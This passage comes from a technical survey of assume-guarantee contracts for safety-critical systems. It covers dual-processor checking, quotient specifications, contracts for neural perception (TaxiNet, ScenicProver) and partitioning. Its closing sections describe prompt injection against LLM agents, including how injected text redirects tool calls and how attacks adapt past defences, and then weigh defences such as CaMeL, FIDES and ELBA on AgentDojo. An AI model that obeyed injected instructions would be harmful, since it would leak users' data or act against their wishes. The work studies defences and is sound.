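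The obvious weakness is that both processors could fail and produce the same wrong answer. The analysis found three others. To illustrate them, suppose f outputs a brake command for obstacles within 60 m, and the true distance is 50 m.

| Assumption discovered | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ | Both wrongly decide not to brake |
| If two working processors receive different inputs, their outputs differ | One receives 70 m and the other 80 m, and both decide not to brake |
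| If the inputs differ and at least one processor is faulty, the outputs differ | The faulty processor receives 50 m but decides not to brake, and the working one receives 70 m and agrees |
| If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one | Both receive 70 m and decide not to brake |

Even a distributor as simple as a solder joint between two wires can send two different values. A bad joint can weaken the voltage so that one processor reads a 1 and the other a 0, much like the halfway voltage in Abadi and Lamport's circuit.

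The second assumption is the easiest to miss. An engineer might simplify the analysis by replacing f with a particular function such as x + 1. Different inputs would then always produce different outputs, and the problem would never appear. Rushby's model checker can leave f unspecified, so it also covers functions that give the same output for different inputs, as any yes-or-no decision must.

Designers can remove this assumption by making each processor pass its input to the checker along with its output. The checker then compares 70 m with 80 m and raises the flag. Rushby considers the first and third assumptions safe enough because violating them takes two faults at once. That is reasonable for random, independent hardware faults, but a programming error in both copies would produce the same wrong answer every time.

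The fourth assumption remains because no comparison within the pair can detect a wrong input that both processors receive. Designers who use the pair therefore need another safeguard, such as a second sensor with its own wiring.

### Specifying a missing part

A manufacturer often has a requirement for the whole system and most of the parts, and needs to write the specification for the last one. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* notes that companies generally do this by rules of thumb. The quotient is a way to calculate it. If the system contract is (Aₛ, Gₛ) and the existing parts have the contract (Aₑ, Gₑ), the missing part gets the contract

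A = Aₛ ∩ Gₑ

G = (Gₛ ∩ Aₑ) ∪ ¬(Aₛ ∩ Gₑ).

The missing part may assume whatever the system assumes, and that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must provide the system's guarantees and satisfy the existing parts' assumptions. The second term of G only saturates the contract. Any specification that would make the system work refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves the supplier as much freedom as possible.

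Suppose the manufacturer has the brake controller and needs a detector for a vehicle that must stop in daylight on dry roads at speeds up to 20 m/s. The quotient requires the detector to ensure that the vehicle stops and that reports arrive at the stopping distance or farther. Meeting the second condition is enough, because the brake controller then guarantees the stop. The stopping distance at 20 m/s is 50 m, so a cheaper detector with a range of 55 m would qualify, although the original 60 m specification would have excluded it.

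Software can do such calculations for larger systems. *Pacti* (2023) describes such a tool and gives a small example in which a system receives a number i, no greater than 1, and must output at most 2i + 1. An existing part turns i into at most 2i, so it is enough for the missing part to add no more than 1. For complicated contracts, a tool may return something stricter than the exact quotient. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), which covers specifications in a restricted form of temporal logic, proves that the result of its method always refines the exact quotient. A part that meets this stricter contract will fit, but a less strict one might have been enough.

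### A robot controller specified by quotient

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) used the quotient to specify a controller that a language model would design for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to drive 12 m to a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker crossing its path. Its perception, localisation and drive were fixed, and each assumed that the controller would not turn the robot too fast. Perception, for example, was accurate only if the robot turned at no more than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view.

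Damera and colleagues compared the quotient's requirement, which included the turning limits, with one that stated only the mission and treated the other components as perfect. Since the controller receives only reported positions, they also converted the 0.40 m into a margin it could check. They added 0.30 m for perception errors and 0.04 m for other tolerances, which gave 0.74 m, and then added the distance the robot and the worker could cover between the observation and the controller's next command.

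They tested both requirements on 384 candidate designs in 482 simulated scenarios. A design counted as safe if it still met the system requirement when the other components performed only as well as their contracts guaranteed.

| Requirement | Designs admitted | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the quotient | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mission only | 112 | 24 | 88 |

The tests for the mission-only requirement used perfect stand-ins for the other components, as unit tests often do. A perfect stand-in never reports a position late or wrongly, so these tests could not distinguish the 24 safe designs from the 88 unsafe ones. The quotient's requirement admitted only 12 designs, although at least 24 were safe, because its added margins made it stricter than the exact quotient.

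Ordinary trials did not reveal the difference either. In 30 standard runs with the real components in the simulator, one of the unsafe designs kept its distance from the worker every time. Damera and colleagues then searched for harder conditions that were still within the other components' contracts. In those conditions, the same design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 m. The design chosen under the quotient's requirement stayed more than 1.4 m away, but it was run only four times in these conditions.

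Another controller passed every mission-only test, but before stopping it turned at 1.2 radians per second, above the limit of 1.0 that localisation assumed. In all nine runs, the robot stopped 0.26 m from the dock and reported that it had arrived. This controller failed the quotient's requirement in every test scenario because that requirement includes the turning limit.

It is less clear from the experiment whether the quotient is better than a careful description in words. Damera and colleagues also gave the language model a plain-language task that listed every component's limits, and it chose a safe design. The results therefore support telling a designer what the neighbouring components need, but give less support to any particular way of working that out. The quotient's practical advantage is that software can recalculate it when a neighbour's contract changes. In six attempts at each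 form of the task, the language model never wrote an acceptable controller of its own, so it chose from the menu instead.

The algebra describes sets of traces but does not check whether any machine could produce them. For example, a quotient might require the detector to report an obstacle before it comes into view. Damera and colleagues addressed this by hand-writing a controller that met their requirement.

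### Which assumptions researchers state

Contracts help only if people write their assumptions down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined this for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and labelled each by type. An assumption could have several labels.

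| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model and its accuracy | 53.8% |
| External conditions, such as other road users and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical limits, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27%. However, the papers stated assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or the existence of a workable plan. They also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system included one. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in a particular set of states.

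Li and colleagues counted the assumptions that papers state, not how often anyone checks them before deployment or monitors them during operation. They observe that researchers rarely write assumptions in a precise and testable form. They caution that the broad label for mathematical models may hide some sensing assumptions, that page limits may explain some omissions, and that engineers of deployed systems may do better than academic papers suggest.

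The survey includes one good example of a testable sensing assumption, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. For the vehicle's detector, this could be "at most one missed report in any ten". The planner's designers would then know how much flicker to tolerate, and a simple counter could check the assumption while the vehicle drives. Li and colleagues recommend stating such limits on missing data, delay and detection rates, and showing how the guarantee changes when sensing gets worse. The second recommendation is easy to follow for the braking contracts. If the detector's range falls from 60 m to 50 m, the top speed on a dry road falls from 22.1 to 20 m/s.

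## Giving a learned component a contract

In the braking example, engineers can check the brake controller's contract by analysing its program and measuring the brakes. The detector's contract guarantees a report at 60 m, but the detector is a neural network. Its program is mostly a long list of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the detector will meet that guarantee.

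### Pedestrians and pixels

For ordinary software, engineers can write the specification first, stating the correct output for each input or the rules for computing it. Machine learning developers instead choose a dataset and a training objective, which only imply a specification (Kroll and Berzins, 2022, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Testers then have no explicit specification to check the network against. Yet safety standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars call for a complete specification before operation (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*).

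"Detects every pedestrian" is hard to write as a formula over pixels. The formula would have to state which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, in any clothing, from any angle, perhaps half hidden by a van. Even a small image contains many values. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its images are only 360 × 200 pixels, but with three colour values per pixel, each contains 216,000 numbers. An engineer who could write the pedestrian formula could run it as the detector and would not need a network.

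Engineers can write other formulas over pixels, such as one requiring that the network's answer stay the same when an image changes slightly. But a network that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies this requirement.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. A contract for the detector therefore has to relate its output to the world, such as "if a pedestrian is within 60 m, the detector reports one." This is easy to write, but checking it requires knowing where the pedestrians are. Testers know this in a simulation or from labelled images, but on the road the vehicle has only the detector's output.

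Researchers have three main ways to give a neural network a contract. They can assume a limit on its errors, model them statistically, or work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

### Bounding the error

Engineers can choose a limit on the error in a learned component's estimates and prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the error stays within that limit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that does this with "perception contracts".

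Suppose the detector reports an obstacle when it estimates that the obstacle is 60 m away, and the estimate can be wrong by up to e metres. In the worst case, the obstacle is actually 60 − e metres away. The vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it is safe at that speed if e is at most 10 m. At 22 m/s it needs 59.4 m, which leaves 0.6 m for error. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, so it covers any network whose error stays within the limit.

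It is hard to show that a network stays within its error limit. TaxiNet's estimates were wrong by about 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on average, but an average does not limit the largest error. Some errors also cannot be measured in metres, because a detector that misses an obstacle gives no distance. If the network exceeds the limit on a single image, the proof no longer applies. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) add in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such contracts give no way to quantify how safe the system is once a component has broken them.

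### TaxiNet and the confusion matrix

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated a probability instead. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's engineers wanted the aircraft never to stray more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

The researchers first divided the possible positions and headings into a few ranges. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true range led to each estimate. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading, with the three ranges numbered 0 to 2:

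| True range | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Next, they replaced the camera and the network with a random choice that follows these percentages. At each step, the aircraft has a true position and heading, the tables supply an estimate, the controller reacts to it, and a model of the aircraft's movement gives the next position. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The heading table has nine entries however large the network is, so the method also works for networks too big to analyse directly.

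TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly in only 70% of the images. But one wrong estimate need not take the aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller gets a new estimate from the next image. If the aircraft stays in range 2, for example, the probability of three wrong estimates in a row is 11% under the model (0.484³). This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but consecutive images look alike, so one misleading image is often followed by another.

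The zero in the table also makes this error impossible in the model. The error never occurred in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence it could still occur in as many as one image in 700. The researchers experimented with confidence intervals for the final probability to allow for such sampling error. They had no remedy for the more basic assumption that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images.

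### Working back from the brakes

Engineers can also start from the planner and the brakes and calculate what the detector must report, as with the weakest assumption for the brake controller. Suppose the vehicle's camera takes ten images per second. At 20 m/s, the vehicle moves 2 m between images, so the camera takes six images while the obstacle is between 60 m and 50 m away. After one report, the planner keeps braking until the vehicle stops, so the detector has to report the obstacle in at least one of the six images, which is much easier than reporting it in all of them.

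This condition also shows that accuracy per image is a poor measure of safety. A detector that misses every second image is right only half the time but always meets the condition, while one that is right 90% of the time could violate it by missing six images in a row.

Researchers from the same group applied this approach to TaxiNet in a separate study. The approach produces a condition that testers can check on recorded image sequences. However, the condition may be too strict for any available network to meet, and the calculation does not show how to build a better network.

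Checking the condition during a journey is harder. If the detector first reports an obstacle at 35 m, a monitor can infer that the detector missed it in earlier images, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A useful monitor therefore has to detect signs of trouble earlier. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network that they expected would identify images it was more likely to get right. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or enters a safe state.

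Three images in a row would fail the check only 0.6% of the time if the failures were independent. A run of failures may therefore mean bad weather or a faulty camera, and either is a good reason to stop. But the network can still be wrong about an image that passes.

### When the weather changes

Statistical methods can support a more realistic contract for the vehicle's detector. Suppose engineers test it on 3,000 obstacles in clear daylight, and it reports every one by 60 m. They can then be 95% confident that it does this for at least 99.9% of obstacles, because a detector that missed more than one in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The contract becomes:

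- **Assumption:** the obstacles and images resemble those in the tests.
- **Guarantee:** the detector reports a stationary obstacle by 60 m with a probability of at least 99.9%, at 95% confidence.

Now suppose that in fog the detector reports only 90% of obstacles by 60 m, so it misses one in ten instead of one in 1,000. Even if the vehicle meets only 5% of its obstacles in fog, its overall failure rate rises to about 0.6%, six times the limit in the contract. The detector has still satisfied its contract, because the fog violated the assumption. Another 300,000 tests in daylight would make the engineers more confident only about how the detector performs in daylight.

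These figures are invented, but real networks can get much worse. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be 72.6%, which is wrong for both.

They therefore built a separate confusion matrix for each condition and joined the resulting models in sequence. Suppose an aircraft has a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway on a bright stretch and, if it stays on, a 5% chance of leaving it on the dark stretch that follows. The total chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. The full method also tracks where the aircraft is likely to be when the light changes, because an aircraft that is already off centre is more likely to leave the taxiway. Watson and colleagues also derived rules that limit the error probability when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

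This works only for conditions that an expert has listed and collected images for. Testing every combination of four kinds of weather and three kinds of light would take 12 sets of tests, or 36,000 obstacles at 3,000 per set. Accidents can also depend on rarer combinations. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. They add that it is unclear how developers could know when they have collected enough driving scenarios.

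### ScenicProver

Engineers can avoid some of this testing if they can prove a contract for some of the conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, November 2025) presents a tool for this. Engineers describe each component by its inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions. The component can be readable code or a black box.

The contracts are written in temporal logic, and their formulas can refer to anything in the simulated world. One guarantee for a braking system is that whenever there is a car ahead, the reported distance is within 0.1 m of the true distance. The formula does not refer to pixels, because the simulator provides the true distance.

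The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- **Tests:** it runs random simulations and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence.
- **Proofs:** an engineer supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a program can check. A valid proof counts as 100%.
- **Assumptions:** an engineer enters a probability and a confidence, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

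If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool calculates that both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail together. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

In the main case study, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which is never outside the range between the radar and laser readings. If those two are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading.

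Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for wide cars in dry weather, which made up about 35% of cases. They spent eight hours simulating the other 65%, where perception was accurate with a probability of at least 93.34%. Combining the two parts gave a probability of at least 95.59% across all cases. They also assumed that full braking works as specified at least 99% of the time, so the lower bound for the whole car was 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%.

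A second case study involved a drone that had to stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor. The table compares the results with a baseline that used the same computing time but no proof for the favourable conditions:

| System | Baseline | With the proof | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the car, the method with the proof did better in 15 minutes than the baseline did in eight hours. For the drone, no simulation failed under either method. The baseline had 1,752 successful runs, while the method with the proof had 1,738, plus nearly 2,000 cases that the proof covered without simulation. This larger total halved the upper bound on the failure rate.

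Only the drone's baseline tested the whole system, although Vin and colleagues describe both baselines that way. The car's baseline tested only the perception system, then used the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. A car can sometimes keep its distance despite an inaccurate reading, so testing the whole car might have given a better result than 91.55%. The study therefore shows that proving part of a contract reduces the testing needed, but it doesn't show how much better this is than testing a complete car.

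The case study also contained no neural network. Each simulated sensor added an error to the true distance, which for the camera was a small amount of random noise. The result applies only to the simulation, and only if the manufacturers' guarantees are true. Even then, the car could come too close in up to one run in 18.

### Checking a contract in a new place

A manufacturer may want to know whether a contract from one city still applies in another. Peper and colleagues propose a way to measure this, in three steps:

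1. **Build a model.** They replace each probability in the confusion matrix with a range. TaxiNet's 51.6% for heading range 2, for example, would become about 49% to 54% at 95% confidence.
2. **Verify it.** A model checker finds the lowest chance of success that any values within the ranges allow.
3. **Validate it.** They collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there still lie within the ranges.

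The result is a minimum success rate with a confidence level, such as "we are 70% confident that the system succeeds at least 58% of the time here".

They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four sets of runs in the original environment, the validation step gave a confidence of 65% to 78%. In ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias, it gave 0%.

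This separation is clear, but the cases were easy. Even the mildest of the ten biases cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%, and the comparison left out smaller biases that the researchers could not classify with certainty. Counting the successes in the 1,000 runs they collected in each new environment would have exposed the same problem. The method would be more useful where accidents are too rare to count but errors in perception are common.

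The confidence figures also need care, because Peper and colleagues calculate a separate confidence for each small region of the agent's surroundings and report the median, so up to half the regions may fit the model less well. The theorem behind the two-level statement covers their most conservative method, which uses the lowest confidence instead of the median. The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the regions. In one comparison, doubling their width cut the guaranteed success rate for the same agent from 99.98% to 3.6%.

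### What a language model can promise

A language model is harder to specify than a detector because its output can be any text. Developers can still guarantee the output's format, because the model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and a program can rule out every token that would break the format. A program can also block any action in the output that is not on an approved list. Like the brake controller's limit of 5 m/s², these guarantees come from ordinary code that engineers can verify, so they hold for any model.

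Zheng and colleagues argue in a 2026 research agenda, without measurements, that contracts for such models should cover more than format. If a model reports a pedestrian, the contract should also fix the units and coordinates, how long the report remains valid, how the model expresses uncertainty, and what it outputs when it cannot determine an answer. They stress that such a contract records what developers expect but does not by itself guarantee it, because a model can fill in every field as required and still report a pedestrian who is not there.

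For the calendar agent from the hazard analysis, the possible promises look like this:

| Promise about the email to Bob | Can a program guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| It contains a recipient, a date and a time | Yes, by checking the format |
| The recipient is attending the meeting | Yes, by looking at the calendar |
| It gives the time that is in the calendar | Yes, by copying the time from the calendar |
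| Its explanation for the change is true | No |

The last promise fails for the same reason as "detects every pedestrian". No formula can determine from the words alone whether they are true, and the program has no independent record of why the user moved the meeting.

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking a model's output independently wherever engineers can formally specify what counts as correct. The drone study did this by using Lean to check proofs written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent wrote them in a few minutes, whereas people had taken a long time to write the car's proofs by hand. Nobody had to trust the agent, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. But Lean cannot check whether the contract accurately describes a real drone, so people still have to judge that.

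Where no such check exists, developers can only measure how often a model is right. If it answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, they can promise about 95% for similar questions. Like the detector's 99.9%, this figure may not hold when users ask about something else. Developers also have to measure it again whenever they replace the model. The other components therefore have to tolerate false statements in the correct format. In the automated vehicle, for instance, a language model's report that the road is clear should never be enough to release the brakes.

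## Separating components and restricting what flows between them

Engineers can limit what a component can affect even when they cannot predict everything it will do. The braking contracts depend on such a limit, because they assume that nothing delays the detector's reports or overrides the brakes. Older airliners limited interference by giving each main function its own computers, which Rushby calls a federated arrangement. Newer aircraft run several functions on shared computers, so partitioning has to protect each function as well as separate computers would.

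### Memory, processor time and the network

A separation kernel is a small program that runs beneath all the others on a processor and exists only to keep them apart. It gives each program its own area of memory, so a faulty program cannot overwrite another's data. It also decides when each program runs, so none can take all the processor's time. A separation kernel does so little that engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than a full operating system.

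Suppose the automated vehicle's detector and planner share a processor, and the kernel divides every 0.1 s into 0.07 s for the detector and 0.03 s for the planner. If the planner needs at most 0.03 s for its calculation, a report that just misses the planner's turn waits about 0.1 s for the next one, and the brake command follows at most 0.03 s later. The total delay of about 0.13 s is well within the 0.3 s the designers allowed the planner, however many people are on the pavement.

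The crowd can still slow the detector. If each image takes 0.14 s to process instead of 0.07 s, the detector handles five images per second instead of ten. The vehicle then moves 4 m between processed images, so the detector gets at most three chances to report an obstacle between 60 m and 50 m, instead of six. Partitioning keeps the slowdown from spreading to the planner, but the detector may still break its own contract.

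Networks need similar protection from faulty transmitters. A faulty component cannot reliably control its own transmissions, so designers put additional devices between the components and the network to limit when or how often each component may transmit. Those devices can fail too, for example when radiation disturbs their circuits, and Rushby describes their design as very demanding.

Partitioning helps most when engineers add a component. Rushby writes that it preserves the properties the system already had, so engineers who add a cabin display do not have to recheck whether the autopilot gets enough processor time. They still have to configure the partitions correctly. The configuration of an aircraft's shared computers lists the programs in each partition and the channels between them. It takes up many megabytes, and one wrong entry could open an unintended channel.

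### The sanitizer

Separation alone is enough to meet some requirements. If the configuration contains no channel from a secret partition to an unclassified one, either directly or through other partitions, no secret can reach the unclassified partition by a permitted route. Engineers can prove this without examining the programs inside the partitions.

Most useful systems must let some information through. Rushby's example has three partitions: secret, sanitizer and unclassified. The sanitizer removes whatever the unclassified partition should not see. The only channels run from the secret partition to the sanitizer and from the sanitizer to the unclassified partition, so no information can bypass the sanitizer. This does not show that the sanitizer works, because one that copied every secret unchanged would fit the same configuration.

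The automated vehicle might use this design to send camera recordings to its manufacturer through a program that blurs faces. Partitioning lets engineers prove that every recording passes through this program. The program is a learned component, so they have to test whether it finds every face.

Separating components does even less to show that a system is safe in the everyday sense. The vehicle stops because the detector, planner and brakes work together correctly, and removing channels between components cannot guarantee that. The false touchdown signals on Mars Polar Lander also travelled along a planned pathway, so partitioning would not have blocked them.

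### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a related requirement called freedom from interference, which means that no failure in one element can cause another to fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. If a brake controller graded D shares a processor with an ungraded parking display, the manufacturer must either develop both to grade D or show that the display cannot interfere with the brakes. The standard's software guidance lists three kinds of interference: through memory, through timing and execution, and through the exchange of information. These closely match the resources that aircraft designers partition.

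Freedom from interference allows some influence between components. The display may delay the brake controller by a millisecond as long as the brakes still act within the required 0.2 s. A designer protecting secrets might have to forbid the same delay, because a program could reveal information by varying it. Freedom from interference also does not cover a power cut that stops both programs at once. ISO 26262 uses the stricter term "independence" when designers must also exclude shared causes of failure.

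### Agents that read, hold secrets and send

An agent built on a language model becomes risky when it reads text from untrusted sources, holds private data, and can send messages. Without private data, it has nothing to disclose, and without a way to send data, it cannot disclose any to an outsider. If it reads only its user's requests, it takes instructions from nobody else, although it can still make mistakes, as the calendar agent did.

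The combination is dangerous because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is meant to process as one stream. It may treat a passage as an instruction when it was only supposed to read it, which researchers call prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist this, but training gives no guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Designers who need a guarantee therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction and restrict what it can do when that happens.

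Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this general principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
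| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
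| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the untrusted text | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt after it has served its purpose | Only the steps before the deletion |

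Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their manager. Under the second pattern, the agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the manager's address. Text in a calendar entry cannot add another email or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

A simpler rule is for a monitor to permanently withdraw every tool that injected instructions could use, by the time the agent receives its first untrusted text. Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that the agent then leaks only what it would also have leaked with a model that ignored such instructions. Noninterference would be too strict a standard here, because it would reject an assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free for a meeting.

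The proof assumes that each injected instruction produces a single tool call, and that the secrets do not affect when the model follows such an instruction. Dongol also notes that an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message cannot answer that message, and that a monitor that refuses every call satisfies the definition. Designers therefore have to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

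### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on every value. In CaMeL, a privileged model makes the plan, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) shows how these parts work together, using a three-line plan for a user's request to find Bob's email address in the "general" channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m.

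1. The privileged model sees the request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages. It attaches labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. This model has no tools, so all it can do is return a value. The interpreter stores the value with a label showing that it came from the channel.
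4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the proposed call and the labels of its contents to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny".

Messages in the channel can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before any of them were read. They can still influence the address. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient, so the interpreter blocks the last step because the address came from text that other people wrote.

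The refusal protects the user if the address is wrong, but it also blocks the request when the address is right. If the agent had taken the address from a company directory labeled "trusted", the same program would have succeeded. Whether CaMeL is useful therefore depends on where the necessary information is.

CaMeL detects the problem only at the last step, after it has called a tool and a model. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. They translate the program into a state machine and use a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, they give the privileged model a description of the path and have it revise the plan. They can also check liveness requirements, such as "every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed", which CaMeL cannot naturally express because its policies examine one call at a time. Their method treats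 a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES

CaMeL's plan must cover every case in advance because the planner never sees what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft in which the agent chooses its next step after each result.

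FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and by who may read it, and anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If it opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and policies can then block consequential actions such as payments. A separate policy lets the system send a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

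Some tasks require the planner to know a little about the hidden text. For example, if the user wants a meeting added to the calendar whenever an email requests one, the planner must know whether the email contains a request. FIDES can have an isolated model read the email and return only yes or no. The email can then pass only one bit to the planner, which the designer may consider acceptable. But the email's possible influence grows with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations, and even one bit matters if it decides whether the agent makes a payment.

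### Protection and lost usefulness

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The cost was in ordinary tasks, shown here as the percentage completed when there was no attack:

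| Environment | No protection | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, task completion fell from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Under the same policies, but without hiding data in variables, it was only 42%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

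The count of zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them. They also chose the labels with knowledge of the attacks, treating a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own email has no list of attacks to work from. The result shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

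Several groups reran CaMeL in 2026. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without its policies, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the runs. With them, it completed 37.5% with either model, although 16 tasks are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 64%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun on all of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded and it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and the SecureClaw group had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test. Still, they agree that CaMeL gives strong protection but leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished.

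Garby and colleagues' figures also show the architecture's effect separately from that of the policies. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 runs. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The policies stopped the remaining attacks in every run that finished, but they also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

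This does not mean that designers can safely drop the policies, because the benchmark's attacks are now too weak to test them. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran the Slack tasks with four 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, with or without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case for their system, ELBA, by forcing the model that reads the data to carry out the attacker's instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none succeeded with policies in 735 runs per model.

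In ELBA, the model writes programs in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden operations before they run. A model that has read untrusted text can keep using tools, but its permissions drop to those of the text's source. When both systems enforced policies, ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. In the worst-case test, however, enforcing the policies reduced the number of tasks Opus 4.8 completed from 557 to 312 out of 735.

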